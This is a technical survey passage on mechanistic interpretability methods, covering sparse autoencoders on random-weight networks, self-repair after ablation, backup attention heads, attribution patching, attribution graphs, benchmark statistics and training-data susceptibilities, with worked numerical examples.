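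One way to test Bushnaq's objection is to train an autoencoder on the activations of a network with randomised weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any sensible features must come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder. Sam Marks reported in the same discussion that he, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had done this with the MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Most features were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else, the best features responded to a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

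Marks also compared whole dictionaries by matching each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary. The average similarity was above 0.95 for two autoencoders trained from different starting points on the same trained network. It was below 0.3 when one autoencoder was trained on a trained network and the other on a random network, though he gave that figure from memory.

Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer transformer. Adam Jermyn, who worked on it, said in the discussion that the autoencoder was much less interpretable on random weights. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the automated scores were less clear. The two networks scored similarly, possibly because the random one had many single-token features, and the trained network scored higher only after a correction for this.

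In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a much smaller difference in larger models. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both trained and random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to predict whether the feature would be active on marked tokens in new texts. This is one of the less compute-intensive scoring methods from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

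In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance. The features in the random networks therefore depended on the consistent identity of words, which a network can preserve without learning anything.

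A short calculation shows how it could do so. Suppose the vector for a word is Dz, where z contains a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies this vector by a matrix W produces

W(Dz) = (WD)z

After a purely linear layer, the same features are active but in new directions, and an autoencoder can look for these just as well as for the old ones. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers seemed to preserve this sparse structure and sometimes to increase it.

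These studies conflict less than they appear to. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random weights in Pythia-70m, the model Marks and colleagues used, and the gap between random and trained weights narrowed in larger models. The choice of activations may matter too. Marks and colleagues trained on MLP layers, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries the original word vector past every layer even in a random network.

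The main difference, though, is in what counts as a good feature. A feature for the word "man" is easy to describe and gets a high automated score, but it would not interest a researcher looking for signs of computation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as expected if later layers compute more abstract properties, but stayed low in random networks. The autoencoders had therefore found something produced by training that the usual scores did not measure.

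Autoencoders can also find meaningful structure more easily in language models, even random ones, because words already have meaning. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on transformers that play chess, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, involves several squares, so it can't be identified from a single token.

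Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma-2-2B, this version's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. For changing one fact about a city without changing others, this version scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder scored 0.72.

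This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the autoencoder could still learn directions much closer to real features than chance would produce. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still uncomfortably high for random directions. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

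### Present in the recording but not used

Structure learned in training may still play no part in a particular behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named, followed by different tasks. For a Spanish passage, the J-lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language.

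They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question. The model named the language as French, and its choice of author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time but had little effect on the other two tasks. A recording alone would have suggested that "Spanish" played the same role in all four tasks.

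Gurnee and colleagues' swap showed that the word's presence at the question did not determine how the model continued. It does not rule out that the model uses this representation to continue the passage, because they changed only the activations at the question, and the model could still have identified the language from the passage itself.

The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and had it write more. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length somewhere in its activations, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When they asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.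 The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence that the model used a record of length that the J-lens did not pick up, because there was little to swap when the J-lens showed no numbers.

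## Measuring the effects of components, one at a time and all at once

To find out whether a network uses the information found in a recording of its activity, researchers usually alter one component at a time and rank components by how much the output changes. This ranking can be wrong because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the alteration. Altering components in combination would help, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. Several methods therefore estimate a large number of effects from a few runs.

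### When later layers compensate

Researchers can measure a layer's contribution to an answer in two ways. The layer's direct effect is the part of a logit, such as the one for "baseball", that comes straight from that layer. Researchers can calculate it because, if the last rescaling factor stays fixed, a logit is a weighted sum of what the layers have added to the residual stream. The layer's total effect is the change in the logit when researchers replace the layer's output and rerun everything after it.

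McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer also takes away information that later layers need. The team used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of each attention and MLP layer in turn with its output on other prompts.

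In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the correct answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which reduce the most likely token's logit in the intact model, reduced it less once an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

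Compensation by later layers can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose layer A adds 2 to the correct logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when A is removed. Layer B adds 1, and nothing compensates when it is removed. The total effects are 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so B looks more important even though A contributes twice as much in the intact model.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. It defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

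Researchers removed individual attention heads and found that the rest of the model often compensated, an effect called self-repair. It occurred for many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from one token to the next. On some tokens the model compensated for more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved its prediction.

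Some of this repair requires no other component to do anything. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, and the smaller factor S′ then enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

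If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone has offset almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. One reason to avoid setting a head's output to zero is that this tends to change the ratio more than replacing it with an output from other text.

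Another mechanism involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, even though no backup has taken over the head's job. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The responsible neurons differed between prompts, so researchers cannot correct for them with a fixed list.

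"Repair" may therefore be the wrong word for much of this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that components already oppose each other in the intact model, and that removing one side only exposes the opposition. However, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the answer from the text, and found that 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair came from components other than the heads known to suppress repeated words.

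Compensation also occurs when components are degraded but not removed. The same work used a deliberately poor method to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. In an image model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on what the block computed, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain all of it.

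Rushing and Nanda think the problem is tolerable for researchers who only want to know which components matter. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so a head that loses half its measured effect to compensation will often still stand out. But if the compensation is complete, the head has no measured effect and won't stand out at all.

### Two units that can replace each other

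Suppose a network computes y = min(a + b, 1), and both a and b are 1.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either a or b alone leaves y at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. An experimenter who tested each component separately would conclude that neither unit matters.

Testing every pair would reveal them, but among 10,000 units there are

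10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs, each of which needs its own run. At 1,000 runs a second this would take about 14 hours for one prompt. If three units could replace one another, the experimenter would have to test about 167 billion triples, which would take more than five years at the same speed.

GPT-2 small contains a well-studied case of this kind. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally prefers the right name by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three name movers changes this by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times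 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To look for the backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the 141 heads other than the name movers, once with the name movers present and once without them. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This takes two runs per head on each prompt, plus two shared reference runs.

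The reasoning is easy to follow on the small example. The interaction between two units is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

I(a, b) = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

Once a is removed, removing b has an effect of 0 + I(a, b) = 1. If the experimenter removes several units first, b's effect grows by the sum of its interactions with all of them, including those that involve three or more units. The experimenter gets this total without testing each combination separately, but cannot tell from it which combinations mattered.

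The method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads, which caused similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%. The growth therefore depended on which heads were missing, since similar damage elsewhere did not produce it. When they removed the name movers and held the recovered heads at their original outputs to keep them from responding, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

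Methods confined to the intact model do badly because they can give a backup unit the same score as an irrelevant one. If we add a third unit c, also equal to 1, that y ignores, then b and c have the same activation (1), the same effect when removed alone (0) and the same gradient (0, because a + b is already well above the limit). Any score based only on these three numbers must be the same for b and c, even though only b can keep the output at 1 when a fails. The weights do distinguish b from c, but they are hard to use for this in a deep network.

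With this approach, a researcher still has to choose which components to remove first. In the small example, neither a nor b would attract attention. The name movers stood out because they write the name directly to the output and so have large direct effects, which a researcher can calculate for every head from one recording. A pair of interchangeable units deep inside the network, with no direct effect on the answer, would be much harder to find.

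### All the single effects from one gradient

Even testing components one by one is slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which did well on some of the small transformers with known circuits, replaces these tests with estimates from gradients. Let M be the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let h be a component's activation in the run that the experimenter would patch, and h* its activation in the other run. The exact effect of the patch is M(h*) − M(h). For a small change, M is approximately a straight line:

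M(h*) ≈ M(h) + (h* − h) × ∂M/∂h

so the effect of the patch is approximately

(h* − h) × ∂M/∂h

When h is a list of numbers, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. The procedure needs two forward passes and one backward pass (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). The forward passes run the model on the two prompts and record h and h* for every component. The backward pass, the same calculation that computes gradients in training, gives ∂M/∂h for every component. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, these three passes replace 552,960 single-neuron patches.

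In the earlier patching example, where Y = 3 × H2 + X, the activation H1 rose from 2 to 8 and the gradient of Y with respect to H1 is 3. The estimated change in Y is therefore 6 × 3 = 18. This exactly matches the effect of the patch because every step in the chain is linear.

For min(a + b, 1), setting a to 0 changes a by −1 and the gradient is 0, so the estimate is −1 × 0 = 0. The same holds for b. Both estimates are correct, because removing either unit alone doesn't change the output. But a researcher who added them together would predict that removing both also has no effect, when it actually lowers the output from 1 to 0. Attribution patching estimates the effects of every component at once, but it misses the same joint effects that single interventions miss.

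Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which attribution patching gives a component a low score even though patching it would have a large effect. Their modified version, AtP*, corrects for both.

One failure of the gradient estimate occurs in attention. Suppose a head's scores for two tokens are 10 and 0, which gives the first token a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowered the first score by 20, the head's attention would switch almost completely to the other token. But the gradient predicts a change in the weight of only about 0.001, because the softmax curve is almost flat at the original scores. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them.

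The other occurs when a component affects the output by two routes with opposite signs. If it adds 1 directly and subtracts about 1 through a later layer, the gradient estimate is near zero, and a small error in either part can hide an effect that matters. AtP* repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. When the opposing layer is blocked, it no longer cancels the component's direct contribution.

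Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attribution patching beat the other fast approximations they tried and that AtP* improved on it. They also give a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. The bound applies only to components whose own patch has a large effect, so it does not cover the case of a and b.

One could try to recover the pair's joint effect by averaging gradients along a path, as the integrated gradients described earlier do. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 1 until they reach one half and 0 after that. Each unit is therefore assigned an effect of 0.5, and the two add up to the correct joint effect of 1. If a moves alone while b stays at 1, the gradient for a is 0 all the way and a is assigned no effect, so the result depends on moving the right units together.

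Gong and colleagues tested how well gradient methods find backup heads in GPT-2 small. A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients ranked a backup above another head only 58% of the time. AtP* with the blocked gradients did best of the methods run on the intact model, at 66.5%. When they computed AtP* scores with and without the name movers and took the difference, the figure rose to 93.8%, a much larger gain than refining the gradients had given.

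### Swapping every pair of inputs

An experimenter can't tell what a component represents from its importance. Patching can help with that too if the experimenter uses many inputs instead of many components. *Input swap graphs* (Variengien, 2023) takes one component and a set of about 100 sentences. For every pair of sentences, the experimenter runs the model on one but gives the component the activations it would receive from the other, then measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. This requires about 10,000 runs per component.

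The results form a graph in which each sentence is a point, and two sentences are strongly linked if swapping them at that component makes little difference. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into groups of sentences that are interchangeable at that component. If all the sentences in each group share a property that differs between groups, the component probably encodes that property. The experimenter does not have to guess the property in advance.

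The groups for one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small matched the name that the head should copy. The groups for the signals that determine where this head attends matched the order in which the two names appeared. Earlier researchers had reached both conclusions by testing specific hypotheses.

For one head in another model with the same architecture, the sentences fell into two clear groups that matched none of the expected properties. Variengien read the sentences and found that the groups corresponded to the gender of the subject's name. A weak backup head in GPT-2 small showed the same grouping. Gender has no obvious use in this task, and Variengien could not say what the models did with it. The measurements here were interventions, and the result is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that wide measurement can reveal variables nobody thought to look for.

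However, the graph can put two inputs in the same group even when the component stores different values for them. Suppose a component stores c = a + b and the program outputs only whether c is odd or even. Swapping an input with c = 4 for one with c = 6 leaves the output unchanged, so the graph groups the two inputs together. Variengien recommends comparing the full set of next-token probabilities, since two different values are less likely to match on all of them by chance. But if other components compensated for the swap, different inputs would still look interchangeable, however much of the output the experimenter measured.

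Variengien also applied the method to three larger models, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. Swapping inputs within a group disturbed the model less than swapping within groups based on the similarity of the activations, at least when the groups were large. To change the output on purpose, Variengien gave the heads that seemed to copy names an input with a different name. This made the model more likely to produce that name, but in the larger models it never became about as likely as the original name had been, even after changes to more than 10% of the heads.

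### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching gives each component one score for its effect on the output, and a swap graph describes one component at a time. Neither shows how an answer develops from one step to the next. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tried to map these steps. It rewrote each layer's activations as features meant to affect only a few features in the next layer, discarded directions with no effect there, and then used integrated gradients to estimate the strength of each connection.

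Anthropic's attribution graphs serve the same purpose on a much larger scale. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build each graph for a single prompt.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers is called the replacement model, and it computes with sparse features that people can try to label.

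Because the transcoder's predictions are imperfect, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs on the chosen prompt. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly.

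Freezing has a second purpose. Once the attention weights cannot change, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The input to a feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the words of the prompt and from error terms, plus a constant. The strength of the edge from a source to a target is

edge = activation of the source × total weight along all the linear paths to the target

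Suppose a "Dallas" feature is active at 2.0 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.8. A "state" feature is active at 1.5 and connects to the same "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.4. Each edge is the activation times the weight, so the edges are 1.6 and 0.6. If the error terms contribute 0.1 and the constant is −0.3, the total input to the "Texas" feature is 2.0. One backward pass from a target feature gives all the edges leading into it, so the number of passes grows with the number of features, and researchers don't have to test each pair separately.

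The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers estimate how much each feature influences the output through all paths, and remove the features and edges that contribute least. Removing these leaves part of the computation unexplained. The researchers then manually group the remaining features that have similar meanings.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added features for California taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

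This check is necessary because the graph describes the replacement model with its attention frozen. In the real model, changing a feature may also change where later heads attend, which the graph does not represent. The transcoder may also have learned to predict an MLP layer's output through a different computation from the layer's own. If interventions on the real model have the effects the graph predicts, both problems are less likely for the features the researchers tested.

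The earlier example of interchangeable units shows one advantage of such a graph. A network could compute min(a + b, 1) as

y = a + b − r, where r = max(0, a + b − 1)

When a and b are both 1, r is also 1. If r is a feature in the graph, the output has incoming edges of 1 from a, 1 from b and −1 from r, and r has incoming edges from a and b. The graph shows both units. It also shows that removing one has no effect because r falls to 0 at the same time. The gradient of y did not reveal them because it sums the positive and negative routes, which the graph lists separately. A backup that was inactive on the prompt would still be absent from the graph, because its activation, and therefore every edge leaving it, would be zero.

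Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure is a rough guide to how often the method is useful and doesn't measure its accuracy. Their published case studies are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

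The frozen attention weights are the most obvious gap, since the graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another but not why it looked there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Before normalisation, the attention score between two tokens is the product of a vector computed at one token and a vector computed at the other. If each token's residual stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

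score = sum over i and j of a_i × b_j × w_ij

Here a_i is the strength of feature i at the query token, b_j is the strength of feature j at the key token, and w_ij comes from the head's weights. The attention calculation gives every pairwise term, so interactions can be found without a separate run for each pair. However, this explains only a single head's score and does not show whether two heads can replace each other.

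### Comparing the methods

Researchers used to test their new methods on their own tasks with their own measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) set up a common benchmark with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One part compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt. The faithfulness f of the resulting circuit works like the usual patching score, with 0 for the empty circuit, where everything is replaced, and 1 for the full model.

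Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the network, so that nobody can improve a method's result by choosing a convenient size. They then summarise the curve of f against circuit size with two scores. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well, and the area between the curve and 1 is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. A circuit that omits the components that make the right answer less likely may have an f of 1.2, which improves the first score but worsens the second.

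Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best at finding circuits. This agrees with the earlier results for integrated gradients on small transformers and extends them to ordinary models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods find the activations that carry a given variable. Distributed alignment search, which is trained using the high-level model, did best at this. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the individual entries of the activation vectors.

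A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. For min(a + b, 1), the full network produces 1 and the empty circuit produces 0. A circuit that contains only a or only b also produces 1, so its faithfulness f is 1. Adding the missing component as a backup would not improve the score, because the benchmark never removes the component that the backup could replace.

The scores are also averages over a limited number of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how many interventions are necessary before such an average supports a claim. For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of error ε and a probability δ of being wrong, a standard bound requires

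n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives 738 interventions. A margin of 0.01 needs 18,445.

These numbers hold only if the experimenter fixes n in advance. In practice people check the results as they arrive and stop when the results seem good enough, which makes a favourable average more likely to occur by chance. Asiaee uses bounds that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. With a simple version of these bounds, 2,000 interventions give a margin of 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a fixed sample of the same size.

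A better version accounts for how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. We can rule out any value against which the gambler reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, this happens quickly, and the margin after 2,000 interventions falls to about 0.005.

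Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, copying each circuit's activations from runs on the original prompts into runs on altered prompts. The table gives the number of interventions needed to show that a circuit restores at least 90% or 95% of the behaviour.

| Heads in the circuit | Average share restored | At least 90%, simple bound | At least 90%, betting | At least 95%, betting |
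|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

A few hundred runs are therefore enough for a fairly precise claim about one circuit. But the circuit's three heads are name movers, and Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 11%. The heads are hardly necessary for the behaviour, even though restoring them is almost sufficient for it. Repeating either intervention more times would estimate its effect more precisely but would not reveal the effect of the other.

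The result also depends on how severe the interventions are. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of having its value replaced by the one it takes on another image, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee notes that the method can certify a number for a stated set of interventions, but it remains open whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

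Searching through many components requires even more interventions. If an experimenter tests 10,000 components and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, the simplest correction divides δ by 10,000. The fixed-sample bound then requires 2,580 interventions per component for a margin of 0.05, or 25.8 million in total. The betting method would need fewer, but choosing a few dozen candidates with attribution patching and then intervening on those with fresh prompts is still much more practical. This would miss any component that the gradient wrongly scored near zero, so the experimenter should also test some low-scoring components and repeat the search after removing the highest-ranked ones.

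## Measuring how components respond to changes in the training data

Experiments on a finished network can show what a component does, but not why training produced it. To find out what in the data shaped an attention head, researchers could retrain the network on slightly different data and see how the head changed, but every change to the data would need its own training run. The research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators have developed a way to estimate these effects without retraining. They call each estimate a susceptibility and collect the estimates in a table, with components on one side and changes to the data on the other.

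### From random changes in the weights to a response

A physicist can work out how a magnet would respond to a weak magnetic field by observing its random fluctuations when there is no field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks, treating a network's weights like the magnet and a small change in the training data like the field.

A trained network's weights don't fluctuate, so the method has to define how they would. Let w be the list of weights, w* their trained values and L(w) the network's average loss on the training data. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a high loss means a poor prediction. Weights near the trained ones then follow the distribution

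p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ × L(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the "inverse temperature", a term from physics. Their product nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights with low loss, and γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*.

Each component C also needs a quantity that could respond to the data. Baker and colleagues use

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with every weight outside C held at its trained value

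This is the amount by which random changes to that component alone raise the loss.

Now suppose that a fraction h of the training data comes from a different source, such as computer code, on which the average loss is L′(w). Weights that predict code badly become less likely, so the average of φ_C changes. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov[φ_C, L′ − L]

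The angle brackets denote an average over the distribution of weights. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

The second equality holds because the loss on the mixed data is L + h(L′ − L). For a small h, the extra term multiplies the probability of each w by about 1 − hnβ(L′ − L), apart from a rescaling that keeps the total at 1. The average of φ_C therefore changes by about −hnβ times the covariance of φ_C with L′ − L. Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. The covariance is taken over the original distribution, so researchers can estimate the response to new data without training on it.

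The change in the data can be as small as giving more weight to one token in its context, in which case L′ is the loss on that token. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) shows that the response to a whole dataset is the average of the responses to its tokens, so the response to any mixture of tokens can be computed from a table of single-token responses.

### One entry in a small table

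Suppose half the training data is repeated names and the rest is other text, and the trained model has a loss of 2 on each half. We try three equally likely settings of head A's weights.

| Setting | Loss on repeats | Loss on other text | L | φ_A | Loss on repeats − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns each average 1, and their product averages (0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 5/3. The entry for head A and repeated names is therefore

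χ = −(5/3 − 1 × 1) = −2/3

We can check this by changing the data. Let nβ be 1 and let an extra 10% of the data consist of repeats. The three settings now have relative probabilities of 1, e^(−0.1) and e^(−0.2), and the average of φ_A falls from 1 to 0.9334. The formula predicts a fall of 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.0667, and the actual fall is 0.0666.

Let head B be the mirror image of head A, so that changing it raises the loss on other text by the same amounts and never affects repeats. The full table is then

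| Component | Repeated names | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative entry as expression, meaning that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive entry as suppression, meaning that it works against the token. The suppression reading is less secure. In the small table, head B has a positive entry for repeats even though changing the head never affects the loss on them. The entry is positive because the formula subtracts the average loss L, and head B matters less for repeats than for the average text. Baker and colleagues also found no simple relation between suppression in their sense and neurons that directly lower a token's logit.

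### Sampling the weights

Nobody can list every setting of a real network's weights, so Baker and colleagues sample them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. If v is the list of weights in the chosen component and v* their trained values, each step changes v by

−(ε/2) × [nβ × gradient of the loss + γ × (v − v*)] + noise

where ε is the step size and also the variance of the noise. Baker and colleagues set ε to 0.001, nβ to 30 and γ to 300. If a weight is 0.1 above its trained value and the gradient there is 2, the step moves it by −0.0005 × (60 + 30) = −0.045, plus noise with a typical size of 0.032.

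A series of such steps is called a chain. At each set of weights a chain visits, the researchers record the loss on every token of interest, so the chains for one component fill a whole row of the table. Another set of chains, in which all the network's weights move, gives the average of L′ − L that the formula subtracts.

The number of components largely determines the cost, because each needs its own chains. If T is the cost of a training step and F that of running the model on one dataset, then m components and k datasets cost roughly

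m × 100 × (T + kF)

Baker and colleagues used 800 GPU-hours to produce the token-level tables for their small models. They also ran the method on all 384 attention heads in each of two larger open models, at a single point in training. This cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Those sums are modest for a laboratory, but studying many points in training can cost about as much as the training itself.

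Baker and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the difficulty of judging whether the sample is good enough, because successive draws are correlated and the effect of the settings is poorly understood. The choice of γ matters most in directions where the loss is flat, because only γ limits how far a weight moves there. The typical displacement in such a direction is 1/√300, or about 0.058, so the researcher has partly chosen how far the weights can move.

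Elliott and Murfet give an example from physics in which temperature determines whether a structure can be detected. They simulated a magnet as a 20 × 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, divided down the middle by a wall with a one-site gap. They measured how one spin in the left half covaried with the total spin of each half. At an intermediate temperature, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times the covariance with the right, so the wall was detectable from the covariances. Near the temperature at which the whole magnet begins to align, the ratio fell towards 1, although the wall was still there. The setting nβ plays the same part in a network, but researchers can't check the result by looking at the network's structure directly.

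Elliott and Murfet tabulated how six spins covaried with each region of a second grid, which had three regions. Each spin covaried most with its own region, with values of about 25 to 41. For two regions on opposite sides of a wall, the covariance between one region's spins and the other region was 0 to 1. The table also correctly showed that these two regions could affect each other only through the third.

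### Finding the induction heads

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Earlier researchers had worked out what many of its heads do. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has already appeared, for example, they lead the model to predict "Art" after the next "Prior". They rely on heads in the first layer that identify the current and previous tokens. Multigram heads predict common short phrases.

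The researchers took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, including code, patents, emails and legal opinions, and estimated every head's response to each token. They then used principal component analysis to break each layer's table of responses into patterns that pair a group of tokens with a group of heads. A table has approximately low rank if a few patterns reproduce most of it.

One pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads contributed to it about equally, and it separated the beginnings of words from their endings. Baker and colleagues link this to the model having learned to divide text into words. However, their method of estimating the table may exaggerate the pattern, because every head's entry for a token includes the same baseline from the chains in which all the weights move. Any variation in that baseline therefore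 appears in every row.

The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others, including the multigram heads, and in the data it separated repeated sequences from word endings. It accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, and in both layers the split matched the one that earlier researchers had found by disabling heads. It did so in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different starting points. Another pattern partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets, though less clearly.

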